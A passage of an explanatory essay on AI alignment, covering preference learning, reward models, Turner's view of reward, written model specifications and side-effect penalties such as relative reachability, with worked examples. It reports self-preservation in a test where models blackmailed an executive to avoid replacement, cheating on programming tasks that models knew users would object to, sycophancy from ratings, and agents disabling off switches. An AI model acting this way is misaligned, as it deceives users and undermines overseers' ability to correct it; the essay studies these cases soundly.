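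Societies make collective decisions anyway, usually by accepting a rule that sometimes breaks one of the conditions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that anyone needs a single ranking for all of humanity. They think no developer realistically has an incentive to build a machine that serves everyone impartially, and that trying to build one would concentrate power dangerously. They would rather have many systems that each serve different people, within limits that protect everyone else.

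Disagreement is also a poor explanation of the ocean catastrophe. All the delegates want to keep breathing, so any rule based on unanimous preferences would lead to a harmless treatment instead of the catalyst.

### What ratings solve and what they leave

Human ratings greatly reduce the need to list values. Yudkowsky's wheelchair user couldn't fully describe a good rescue, but could easily choose a picture of the mother on the pavement over one of her in mid-air. A chatbot's reward model learns from many comparisons between answers, so nobody has to write down why one is better. It can pick up considerations that the raters couldn't name.

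But the comparisons cover only a tiny share of possible cases, and the model has to extrapolate to the rest. If values add up, a modest number of comparisons may be enough. If their importance depends on context, the model can be badly wrong about a combination absent from the comparisons, and optimisation tends to find such errors. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that raters usually answer a narrow question, such as how well a response follows its instructions. Their answers may be a poor guide to what would be good for a user over several years.

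Ratings also depend on what raters notice. *Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations rather than their flaws, cites evidence that training on ratings often makes models flatter users and sometimes deceive them. Carroll and colleagues suggest this happens because raters judge an answer after reading it, so training can reward whatever wins them over, including an authoritative tone or the omission of awkward facts. Relying on such ratings is close to counting only the preferences a person ends up with.

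A rater may also have no preference to report, like the person asked about the pyramids and the panda. A rating form that requires an answer will record a preference anyway. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) considers letting raters say that they can't compare two options, but doubts that they can reliably tell this apart from merely being unsure which they prefer.

Pooling the ratings also hides disagreement. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that standard training on many people's comparisons amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option a point for each option it beats in each person's ranking. With only two answers, this is a majority vote. Suppose a joke about a minority would benefit seven raters by 1 unit each and harm three by 10 units each. The joke wins seven votes to three, although its total effect is −23. Developers could instead choose raters from the group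 the joke is about, or give more weight to the strongest objection, but then they are deciding whose preferences count.

A narrower question can make ratings more reliable. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) proposes asking which answer better follows a stated principle. If the principle is "maximise length", anyone can check by counting characters. Comparing these judgements with raters' overall choices can also show which principles the raters followed. But most principles that matter are harder to check than length, and someone still has to decide between two answers when honesty favours one and kindness the other.

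### Whether preferences are the right target

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) reviewed 94 research papers on aligning AI with human values. Most used preferences as a stand-in for values, which they didn't define. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this is a mistake, because people form preferences from values and reasons, and a preference alone doesn't include the reason for it.

The traveller who avoids the school route shows why the reason for a preference matters. If she is worried about the children, she will drive past the school in August, when it is closed, but she will still avoid it if she dislikes the speed bumps. A planner that has learned only that she prefers the main road can't distinguish between these reasons. Some preferences are unacceptable whatever the reason, such as an angry user's wish to hurt somebody.

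Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow norms suited to their roles and negotiated by the people affected. A self-driving car should obey the rules of the road. A good general assistant should express uncertainty about what users want, leave hard choices to them, avoid manipulating them, and refuse to harm others. They argue that developers already do something like this, since raters who judge whether an answer is truthful or harmless are applying a standard rather than reporting what they would enjoy.

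One reply is that preferences, understood broadly enough, already include all of this. Russell means preferences over complete futures, which cover a person's concern for honesty, for strangers and for her own later self. On this view, preferences are the right target, and the problem is poor evidence about them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that people already have such a ranking of futures, since they often work out what they prefer only when they have to choose. But they accept that preferences are useful evidence of people's values, so the two sides may disagree less about what to build than about how to describe it.

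*AI Agents and Hard Choices* objects that norms, like preferences, can conflict with no way to rank them. It also predicts that preference data will remain important because there is so much of it. Norms also have gaps, as when the delegates' rule against harming fish didn't protect the towns built on limestone.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that people will agree far more easily on norms than on a ranking of every possible outcome. This is plausible for traffic, where drivers who disagree about almost everything else keep to the same side of the road. But that rule is easy to state and check, unlike "respect the user's values".

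## Whether a machine that understands us would still do harm

The strongest objection to Russell's story is that a machine able to invent the ocean catalyst would presumably know that people need oxygen and don't want to lose it. Language models have made this objection more persuasive, because anyone can now describe the catalyst to a chatbot, ask whether the delegates would be happy with it, and get a sensible answer.

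### The common-sense objection

The psychologist Steven Pinker sets out the objection in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018). He describes a machine that floods a town because somebody told it to maintain the water level behind a dam, and another that puts everyone on dopamine drips to make them happy. He calls such stories "self-refuting" because they assume that people able to build an all-powerful machine would be foolish enough to give it control of the world untested, and that a machine able to rewire brains couldn't understand a simple request. Pinker argues that intelligence includes balancing conflicting goals and working out what a speaker means, such as that "kill the light" means to switch it off. In his view, these abilities are not extras that engineers might forget to install.

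The roboticist Rodney Brooks makes the narrower claim that no program could be smart enough to subvert human society for goals that people gave it "without understanding the ways in which it was causing problems for those same humans", as quoted in Russell's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019). Brooks also expects plenty of warning. In MIT Technology Review's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017), he predicts that annoying machines, and then grumpy ones, will arrive long before a malevolent superintelligence, and that people will adapt the technology as they go. But some faults give no early warning, like the one in Pan and colleagues' motorway simulation that appeared only with larger networks.

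Yann LeCun, who then directed AI research at Facebook, relied on the good sense of the designers instead. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces a 2019 exchange in which Russell described a robot that earns reward only for fetching coffee. A person may switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that disables the person. If the coffee is worth 1 point and the person switches the robot off with probability $p$, the robot earns $1 - p$ on average by leaving the person alone and 1 by pressing the button. It therefore does best by pressing the button, however small $p$ is, although nobody has given it a wish to survive or dominate.

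LeCun answered that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out a safeguard. He is right that a safeguard would work here, but the designers would have to think of the button in advance. If the robot loses $c$ points for pressing the button, it does so only when $p$ is greater than $c$, so a penalty of 1 or more always protects the person.

LeCun expected people to deal with unforeseen harms by adding terms to the objective as problems appeared, much as societies pass laws. He thought this would be easier with machines than with people, because engineers can edit a machine's objective directly. He pointed out that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had since stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell replied that Facebook had therefore put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. Both conclusions are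 fair, because people can correct a news feed's objective after it is in use, but a correction would come too late once a machine had released a catalyst that nobody could recall.

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who also took part, suggested that LeCun might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not willing to accept the remaining risk to humanity. If so, the two could disagree about what to do even if they agreed about how machines work.

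### Foreseeing a harm without counting it

In his reply to Brooks, Russell grants that the machine may well know its plan will cause problems for people. But if those problems involve things its objective leaves out, Russell writes, "They are none of its concern." A machine that scores plans only by the acidity of the sea can predict that everyone will suffocate, but that prediction doesn't change the score. It may even use what it knows about people's wishes, for example to work out who will try to stop it.

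Russell gives the example of a self-driving car, which doesn't start rejecting addresses divisible by 17 when it becomes a better driver. Bostrom calls the general principle the orthogonality thesis: more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal.

Pinker accepts something very similar, arguing in the same article that goals are separate from intelligence. He uses this to show that a clever machine needn't want power, but it equally implies that a clever machine needn't want to do what people meant. He also claims that intelligence includes interpreting intentions, but a machine could interpret an intention without adopting it, just as a good fraudster understands exactly what his victims want without trying to give it to them.

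Russell's reply that the machine will disregard the harm "by definition" also has a limit, because it holds only if the machine's objective is fixed, leaves the harm out and determines everything the machine does. Someone who thinks nobody will build such a machine can accept his logic and still not worry. What a particular system will do therefore depends on whether it can predict what people want, whether its objective refers to what they want, and whether that objective governs its behaviour.

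| Predicts that people want the oxygen | Objective refers to what people want | Objective governs behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | It may use the catalyst by mistake |
| Yes | No | Yes | It may use the catalyst knowingly |
| Yes | Yes | No | It depends on what the system learned to do instead |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | It rejects the catalyst |

The common-sense objection rules out only harm caused by misunderstanding. Alexander (2020), in *Book Review*, shows how an objective can make a machine act on what it knows about people. A machine that treats the order "make paperclips" as evidence of what its owner wants can conclude that she probably wants it to use the metal rod in front of it, not the whole world, and it has a reason to ask if it isn't sure. A machine that only maximises the number of paperclips could make the same inference, but its plans wouldn't change.

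### The dispute over language models

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argued that GPT-4 should make people more optimistic. He addressed researchers linked to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), including Yudkowsky. Critics often said that Yudkowsky's story of the Outcome Pump had made common sense seem very hard to give to a machine, and that GPT-4 plainly had it. Barnett rejected this version of the criticism because MIRI had always expected advanced machines to understand people.

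Barnett's own argument concerned what he called the value identification problem: producing a function that scores outcomes as people would and that people can consult. A machine that understands human values isn't enough, since it might lie or stay silent. But GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to moral questions, and it generally did what users meant instead of what they literally said. Barnett expected later models to tell good outcomes from bad about as reliably as an ordinary person, so that developers could use their answers as the function. He accepted that this wouldn't make a machine care about the answers, but it would solve one of two problems that he thought MIRI had described as hard.

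Part of Barnett's evidence was a 2017 talk by MIRI's Nate Soares, who called Disney's version of the sorcerer's apprentice a "pretty realistic" fictional depiction of AI. Soares explained that the objective Mickey Mouse gave the broom left out other things Mickey cared about. Barnett didn't expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at a task like filling Mickey's cauldron.

In a reply to Barnett's post, Yudkowsky wrote that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He argued that the hard part is getting something into a machine's preferences, as opposed to its model of the world, and that the complexity of human values makes this harder because there is more to get in. He said better prediction helps about as much as smoother ball bearings help someone building a perpetual motion machine. In his 2024 note, he added that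 the burning-building story doesn't contain an AI, which would be odd if the story were about what an AI couldn't understand.

The ball-bearing comparison relies on the large assumption that shaping a machine's preferences is as hopeless as building a perpetual motion machine. Physics rules out perpetual motion, but nobody has shown that shaping preferences is impossible or even close to it.

Other people in the discussion asked how a good judge of values would help. One objected that "ring a random number and ask whoever answers what is good" is also a short instruction, yet telephones haven't solved the problem. Another replied that a person on the telephone is slower than the machine and lacks its context, while a language model could be part of the system that makes the plan. This is an advantage only if the model's judgement controls the plan, which was the point in dispute.

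Another objection was that a system that understands people's wishes may still be more likely to learn a different goal. Suppose training favours goals that are simple to specify given what the system already knows, and that each extra bit of description halves a goal's chances. If serving people's wishes takes 50 bits and a rival goal that earns the same reward takes 40, the rival is $2^{10}$, or about 1,000, times as likely. If a better understanding of the world shortened both descriptions by 30 bits, people's wishes would be much easier to specify, but the rival would still be about 1,000 times as likely. Understanding improves the odds only if it shortens the description of people's wishes by more than it shortens the rival's. Nobody knows these lengths for a real model, so the argument shows only why understanding might not help.

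Barnett's case is stronger on timing. He quotes one of Yudkowsky's associates, who conceded that the two of them hadn't expected AI to handle language so well before it could match people in general science. If AI develops understanding before dangerous abilities, developers can use that understanding. They can have a system reason in readable text, as one person suggested in the replies. They can also build a reward model from a language model, so that it starts with what the language model has learned about people.

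Vojta Kovarik takes a middle position in a reply to Barnett. Kovarik thinks current models do care about people's preferences, and that the real problem is making powerful systems care robustly. Their concern for people would have to extend to new situations, hold up under much stronger optimisation and not compete with other aims. Kovarik would be more hopeful if developers could make models resist jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round their training) without adding separate filters. Developers can test for this, whereas it is unclear what experiment would show that a model "really" cares.

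Strong optimisation is also a problem for Barnett's proposal. He thinks it unreasonable to demand better than human judgement, and he is probably right when the judge checks only a few plans. But suppose the judge badly overrates one plan in a million. A machine that proposes ten plans will almost never propose one of these. A machine that searches a billion will find about 1,000 of them, and will choose them if they score highest. Gao and colleagues' reward models failed in much this way, even though they were useful guides at first.

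### What a reward does to a system

A reward that refers to the right things may still not become the system's goal. Turner (2022), in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, argues that many people misunderstand what reward does. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the system takes action $a$ in situation $s$, receives reward $R$, and then has its network updated by the rule

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha R \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

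$\theta$ is the network's adjustable numbers, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability of taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the steps. The gradient, $\nabla_\theta$, gives the direction that makes the action more likely. The reward only determines how far to move in that direction. Turner, in a preface to his earlier review of Russell's book, compares the reward to a learning rate that varies from example to example. The rule doesn't require the system to represent the reward or to want it.

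Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever in the network led the robot to spot the rubbish and pick it up. The robot may later discover what the button does. If it pressed the button itself, it would become a robot that presses buttons and leaves rubbish on the floor. A robot that aims to clear up rubbish therefore has a reason to leave the button alone.

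Turner argues that training can keep the systems that earn the most reward without making them want reward, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing people who pursue it as their goal. Selection also favours systems that pursue anything that always accompanies the reward. If a robot earns reward for reaching a target, and the target is always the only red object, training selects just as strongly for a robot that seeks out red things.

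The argument has limits, some of which Turner acknowledges. He wrote it about methods that adjust behaviour directly, and he accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as a reward maximiser, would pursue its reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports an objection by the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. Turner has also withdrawn his argument that training couldn't reinforce thoughts about reward because a system would know nothing about reward early in its training. A language model has already read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. He now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that standard training won't produce it spontaneously.

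People often cite models' cheating on programming tests as evidence against Turner. In a later essay, he replies that a model that writes the expected answers into its program has found an unintended way to pass, which is different from pursuing reward for its own sake. By his definition, a reward optimiser would reliably skip the task to get the reward rather than do the task and go without it. In one Anthropic experiment, researchers gradually led Claude towards altering its own reward function, and it did so in well under 1 per cent of trials. This supports Turner, but he admits that researchers can't yet reliably tell why a model acted as it did, since different motives can produce the same behaviour.

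If Turner is right, the delegates' machine might not maximise anything. It might have learned to spread lime and measure the results because training rewarded those actions. A flaw in the reward therefore doesn't imply that the machine will exploit it as far as possible. But if training never rewarded attention to oxygen, there is no reason to expect the machine to consider oxygen either. The machine could also have learned to pursue lower acidity as a goal in its own right, and then it would still have a reason to use the catalyst. Turner advises asking what each reward will teach the system to do, instead of looking for a reward that is safe to maximise.

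### Objectives written in prose

Developers of language models now also describe the behaviour they want in ordinary language. OpenAI's Model Spec explains whose instructions take priority when they conflict, and tells the model to consider the intention behind a request as well as its wording. Anthropic's constitution for Claude gives reasons for much of what it asks, and tells Claude to respect standards that users expect but wouldn't think to mention, such as keeping a program in its existing language. A draft code that Microsoft published in September 2026 requires a model to fail a task rather than break the rules.

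Unlike an acidity score, these documents refer directly to what people want. But they have to affect training before they can affect behaviour. Developers can use them to write example conversations or to instruct the people and language models that grade answers. They can also train a model to recall the relevant passages and reason about them before it replies. Each step can introduce errors. A grader may misread a rule, and a model may learn what satisfies the grader in familiar cases without learning the rule.

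A general instruction such as "Avoid serious harm that the user would object to" has a large advantage over a list of prohibitions, because the model can work out the list itself. The instruction covers the oxygen, the fish, the seaweed and the towns built on limestone. Pinker's point about intelligence is strongest here, because a more knowledgeable model will identify more of the harms. But the model must still decide which harms are serious, and two models given the same instruction could reach different conclusions about whether the delegates would accept the loss of some plankton.

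Microsoft's rule deals with a different danger, which is that a machine that has to succeed has a reason to interpret the rules loosely whenever no permitted plan works. Suppose the delegates want the old pH back within a year, but spreading lime takes 80 years. A machine that follows Microsoft's rule would report that it can't meet the deadline. But the rule excludes the catalyst only if another rule forbids using up the oxygen, so it needs to be combined with a general instruction.

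Training can also work against the documents. If developers reward a model for finishing tasks, they favour models that find a way to finish. GPT-5 often cheated on Zhong and colleagues' impossible tasks, despite instructions to stop and explain the problem.

### Models that know better

Some tests measure what a model knows separately from what it does. METR described o3's cheating to it and asked ten times whether this was what the user wanted. It answered no every time. o3 could evidently predict the user's wishes, but it didn't act on them. A model may judge a cheat more clearly when asked about it directly than in the middle of a long task, which would explain the gap between o3's answers and its behaviour but not remove it.

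In June 2025 Anthropic published a test in which 16 models from several developers controlled a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. The instructions didn't mention blackmail, but Claude Opus 4 tried it in as many as 96 per cent of runs, and several models from other companies did so nearly as often. Models sometimes noted in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then went ahead. Explicit instructions against this behaviour made it less common but didn't stop it.

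The figure is a poor guide to how agents behave at work today, because Anthropic designed the scenario to leave the models few other options and newer models have replaced the ones it tested. It does show that a model can recognise a harm and still cause it. Anthropic's reruns of its 2026 security incidents had mixed results on this point, since clearer evidence restrained Opus 4.7 much more than Mythos 5.

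Successes are harder to count than failures. Nobody writes an incident report when an agent leaves a customer's files alone because the customer obviously wouldn't want them deleted. Tests designed to find failures can show that models sometimes ignore what they know, but not how often that knowledge prevents harm.

### How far the first premise holds

The ocean argument assumes that the machine pursues the stated objective and nothing else. A route planner with a fixed formula does this, but present language models refuse some requests, ask about others and consider many things that users never mention. In one of Anthropic's 2026 incidents, a model stopped when it recognised that the accounts it had entered were real.

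But the argument also works with a weaker premise, that the machine gives the omitted thing too little weight to change its plan. For example, a machine that gives oxygen some weight, but not enough, still chooses the catalyst.

Current agents appear to meet this weaker premise only on some tasks. They usually respect obvious unstated wishes in everyday work, but some have overridden them when the task was hard and the honest option was to give up. The comparison with a weight is also imperfect, because a formula applies the same weight everywhere and a language model may not. METR's cheating rates for o3 varied so much between tasks that a developer who measured its respect for users' wishes on one set of tasks would have learned very little about its behavior on another.

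## Penalising side effects without listing them

The delegates can't give oxygen a weight if they haven't thought of it. Designers can try to get round this with an impact measure, which penalises a machine for how much it changes the world, whatever the change is. The penalty is subtracted from the machine's reward. If this works, designers need to describe only the task.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the total reward at each step as

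$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $r$ is the task reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The baseline $s'_{t+1}$ is the state that designers compare the world to, $d$ measures how far the world has moved from it, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. Designers have to choose the baseline, $d$ and $\beta$. A penalty is more flexible than a ban on irreversible change, which would stop a robot from ever making an omelette. With a penalty, the robot will break the eggs if the reward for the omelette is large enough to outweigh it.

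The most obvious measure of change, the number of things that differ from the baseline, may be the same for sliding a box across the floor as for wedging it in a corner for good. Two better-known measures are based instead on what a change makes impossible or harder to do.

### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

$$R(x; y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right],$$

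where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor. If $\gamma_r$ is 1, this is simply the best available chance of ever getting there. Relative reachability is the average loss of reachability over all states $S$, compared with the baseline:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\left(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\right).$$

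Suppose a room has two rows of three squares. A robot starts at the top left and has to reach the top right, and a vase stands in the square between them. The robot earns 10 points for arriving and loses 1 for each move. It scores 8 if it walks through the vase and 6 if it goes around it along the bottom row.

While the vase is intact, the robot can be on any of the other five squares. Once the vase is broken, the robot can be on any of the six, so the room has 11 possible states. With $\gamma_r = 1$, a robot that hasn't broken the vase can still reach all 11, but a robot that has broken it can reach only 6. The penalty for breaking the vase is therefore $5\beta/11$, while going round it incurs no penalty because the robot can always walk back. Any $\beta$ above 4.4 makes the longer route better, even though nobody specified that the robot should avoid breaking the vase.

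An older measure depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline. It gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible change, so once a robot has to break an egg, the penalty gives it no further reason to avoid setting the kitchen on fire, as Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues point out in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020). Relative reachability penalises the fire more than the egg, but the difference can be smaller than one would like. In a room with many vases, breaking one rules out about half of the possible combinations of whole and broken vases. Breaking another rules out half of the rest, and breaking the tenth adds a penalty of only about $0.001\beta$. Designers could give some states more weight than others, but they would then be stating preferences again.

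### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, penalise changes in how well the agent could achieve a set of other goals. Their reasoning is that a factory robot that breaks an expensive machine makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the one its designers should have given it. The other goals, which they call auxiliary, can be random. For each auxiliary goal $i$, let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the discounted reward the agent could expect if it took action $a$ now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. With $\varnothing$ for doing nothing, the reward becomes

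$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda \, \frac{\sum_i \left| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

The denominator stops the result from depending on whether the auxiliary goals pay in ones or in thousands.

Take the same room, with a discount factor of 0.9 and three auxiliary goals. They pay 1 point per step for the vase being whole, for the vase being broken, and for the robot being on its starting square. A goal that pays from now on is worth 10, and one that starts paying a step later is worth 9. If the robot does nothing at the start, the three goals are worth 10, 9 and 10. If it steps onto the vase, they are worth 0, 10 and 9. The changes add up to 12, and dividing by 29 gives 0.41. Stepping down to the bottom row gives only 0.07. These are the totals for each whole route:

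| Route | Task reward | Relative reachability, before multiplying by $\beta$ | Attainable utility, before multiplying by $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the vase | 8 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Round the vase | 6 | 0 | 0.26 |
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With attainable utility preservation, $\lambda$ has to be between about 10 and 23. If it is lower, the robot breaks the vase. If it is higher, even walking incurs a penalty larger than the reward for the task, so the robot stays where it is.

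Because the formula uses an absolute value, it also penalises the agent for becoming more able to achieve goals. This helps in cases like Russell's coffee robot. A robot that disables its off switch can go on to achieve almost anything, so a penalty for losses alone would not discourage it from doing so. But as Krakovna and colleagues note, the agent may then also hold back from changes people would welcome.

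### What to compare the world with

The starting state is the easiest baseline to record, but using it penalises the agent for changes it didn't cause. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' simulations, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a diner. Once the diner eats it, many states become unreachable. Agents with this baseline took the sushi off the belt, even though they could reach their goal just as quickly without touching it.

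Comparing the world with how it would be if the agent had never acted solves the sushi problem but causes another. Suppose a vase is about to fall off a belt, and an agent earns a reward for rescuing it. Without the agent the vase would have broken, so the agent is penalised for as long as the vase stays whole. In the experiments, agents with this baseline often collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to be smashed.

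The stepwise baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalised once for the rescue and has no reason to undo it. Delayed harm is harder to detect. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole a moment later, and by the time it lands, doing nothing would not save it. Designers therefore simulate and compare two futures, one in which the agent takes the action and then stops acting, and one in which it does nothing from that moment on.

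Even this misses some cases. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that opens the front door to go to the shop. If the agent doesn't close the door behind it, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent receives the penalty for the predicted breakage as soon as it opens the door. From then on, the vase would break if the agent did nothing more, so closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty. They recommend going back to the baseline in which the agent never acted, although that baseline led agents to put the rescued vase back.

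Doing nothing can also be dangerous. If an agent is driving round a bend, doing nothing would cause a crash and spill any coffee in the car, so the agent would not be penalised for spilling the coffee itself. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) add in *SafeLife 1.0* that the agent might decide that taking its hands off the wheel is the least disruptive action.

### Results in grids and in SafeLife

In the 2018 experiments, agents penalised using either relative reachability or attainable utility avoided the bad behaviour in the sushi, vase and box tests when the penalty used the stepwise baseline. The older measure failed the box test with every baseline, because moving the box at all was irreversible, so pushing it into the corner added no further penalty.

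Turner and colleagues tested their method on five small grids, including one with an off switch. It got the best outcome in all five when the agent had an accurate model of the grid and could plan nine steps ahead. Without the model, the agent disabled the switch. Relative reachability, with the never-acted baseline it used at the time, passed three of the five. Five random auxiliary goals were enough to protect a box in one of the grids, which supports the idea that an action that ruins one goal tends to ruin many.

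These grids are tiny, and their designers built each one to show a particular fault. SafeLife is a much harder test. It is based on John Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have, so disturbing one cell can change a pattern some distance away. The agent earns points for creating or removing certain patterns. It earns nothing for green patterns, and the testers measure how much it disturbs them.

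Wainwright and Eckersley tried a simple penalty for each cell that differed from its starting state. When agents had to create patterns in an otherwise unchanging world, the heaviest penalty cut damage to the green cells from 0.35 to 0.13, on a scale where 1 is the maximum, but it also cut the share of the task they completed from 0.48 to 0.27. In a task where new yellow cells kept appearing at random, a light penalty raised the disturbance to the yellow cells from 0.09 to 0.91, because the agent destroyed new growth to restore the starting state, as in the sushi problem. In a third task, agents only had to find the exit, and a very light penalty cut their success rate from 64 to 6.7 per cent without making them any safer.

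*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then tried attainable utility preservation in SafeLife. The game has billions of states, too many to calculate values for each, so the paper used a single auxiliary goal, which was to make large a number that a neural network had compressed the game's image into. The table compares the resulting agents with agents trained the same way but without the penalty.

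| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Create patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |
| Create patterns while others appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

Surprisingly, a penalty based on an arbitrary number worked, and sometimes even raised the reward. Turner and colleagues suspect that it happened to guide the agents' learning. The size of the benefit varied between sets of runs. In another set on the first task, the agents still caused just over half the usual side effects. The researchers also tested the agents on the same levels they had trained on, so the table doesn't show how they would behave on new ones.

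Larger worlds also make the calculations less exact. Krakovna and colleagues rewarded agents for remaining able to do possible future tasks, a method closely related to relative reachability. In small grids, where the reward could be calculated exactly, agents avoided every side effect. A puzzle with three boxes was too big for exact calculation, and agents given an approximate version of the reward still caused about one side effect per attempt, compared with three without the reward.

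### An objective that arrives later

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) argue in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* that a robot should care about goals nobody has given it, since it might receive one of them later. They compare the agent to an Uber driver with no passenger, who waits where many likely customers are within easy reach.

In their model, a person knows the true reward function and will reveal it at some point. Until then, the agent has only a probability distribution over what it might be. Suppose the chance of finding out is $p$ at each step. Before it finds out, the agent does best by maximising

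$$R'(s) = (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[R(s)] + p\,\mathbb{E}[V^*_R(s)],$$

with its usual discount factor multiplied by $1-p$. The first term is the reward it expects from its present state. The second is how well it could do from there, on average, once it knew the true reward. If $p$ is zero, keeping options open has no value of its own. If the person is likely to speak up soon, it matters a great deal.

Turner and colleagues tested their earlier method against this standard by changing the objective after ten steps. They drew 1,000 random objectives for each of two grids. In the box grid, the agent with the penalty did better than an ordinary agent on 78 per cent of the objectives. In a grid where it could bump into a person, it did better on only 49 per cent, and the researchers aren't sure why the results differed. When the new objective was the exact opposite of the intended one, the agent with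 the penalty did only slightly worse than the ordinary one.

This gives impact penalties a purpose, but it doesn't prove that the existing formulas are right. Turner and colleagues have not derived attainable utility preservation from their model. They also warn that an agent trying to keep its own options open might prevent people from correcting it. Their model rules this out by assuming that the person can always reveal the objective, whatever the agent has done. That assumption could fail in the ocean example, because a machine that used up the oxygen might leave nobody alive to correct it.

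### Too much caution and too little

If the penalty is too heavy, the agent does nothing. In the 2019 grids, the episode ended when the agent reached its goal, so finishing meant giving up everything it could have achieved on the auxiliary goals. The penalty for finishing was exactly $\lambda$ and the reward was 1, so no agent with $\lambda$ above 1 finished. Agents in SafeLife also stopped moving when the penalty weight was high enough. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a heavy penalty and lowering it until the agent does something useful. This works in the room with the vase, because as $\lambda$ falls, the robot first goes round the vase and breaks it only at lower values.

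A penalty can also allow a lot of damage if the agent does it gradually. Suppose the orchard machine takes river water a tenth of a unit at a time. Each tenth earns 1 point in apples and incurs a penalty of half a point, so the machine takes it. Under the stepwise baseline, the next tenth is then judged against the slightly lower river, and the machine gains half a point again. It continues until the river is dry, although the last tenth harms the otters far more than the first. If the river ran past a hundred orchards, each machine would be penalised only for its own share of the damage.

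### The ocean again

Deacidifying the sea is a difficult case for an impact measure because success is itself a planetary change. But the penalty doesn't have to distinguish good changes from bad ones. All plans that restore the old pH incur the same penalty for the change in pH, so this part of the penalty doesn't affect which of them is best.

Suppose the designers choose 100 auxiliary goals. Restoring the pH alters the machine's ability to achieve 30 of them, and losing the oxygen alters its ability to achieve 20 more, such as lighting fires and raising cattle. A plan loses $\lambda$ points for each goal affected and, as before, one point for each year it takes. Spreading lime for 80 years scores $-80 - 30\lambda$ and the one-year catalyst scores $-1 - 50\lambda$. With $\lambda = 4$, the lime scores −200 and the catalyst −201, so the machine spreads lime even though the designers never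 mentioned oxygen.

But the machine must also prefer the lime to doing nothing, and in that comparison the necessary change counts in full. If the delegates deduct 300 points for failure, the machine chooses the lime for any $\lambda$ from about 4 to 7. If they deduct only 150, it never chooses the lime, because it does nothing when $\lambda$ is above about 3 and uses the catalyst when $\lambda$ is lower. Designers who followed the advice to start with a high $\lambda$ and lower it gradually would then see the machine go from doing nothing to using the catalyst.

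The result also depends on the auxiliary goals. If only one of the 100 involved oxygen, $\lambda$ would have to be above 79, and the delegates would have to value the task at more than 2,400 points to get any lime. The goals describe what the machine could do, and because it doesn't need oxygen, few of them may depend on it. If the machine could put the oxygen back later, it might treat the loss as reversible, unless its description of the world included the people who had died in the meantime. So the designers no longer have to list everything valuable, but they still need a description of the world that represents those things.

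Each baseline has a problem at this scale. If the baseline is the starting state, fishing and farming count as changes, so the machine has a reason to stop them. If the baseline is a world in which the machine never acted, a healthy sea counts as a deviation, so the machine has a reason to let the acid return once it has collected its reward. The stepwise baseline avoids both problems, but when the machine released the catalyst, it would have to predict that the sea would absorb a quarter of the atmosphere's oxygen over about 70 years. It would also have little reason to clean up afterwards.

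I think a side-effect penalty can allow the change in acidity and rule out the oxygen loss if a less disruptive plan exists, the task is worth its unavoidable impact, and the impact measure includes oxygen levels.

### Language-model agents

A language model with access to someone's files and email has far too many possible states for anyone to calculate which remain reachable. Most recent work on its side effects uses a different comparison, between what the agent did and what the user authorised. *Task Success Is Not Enough*

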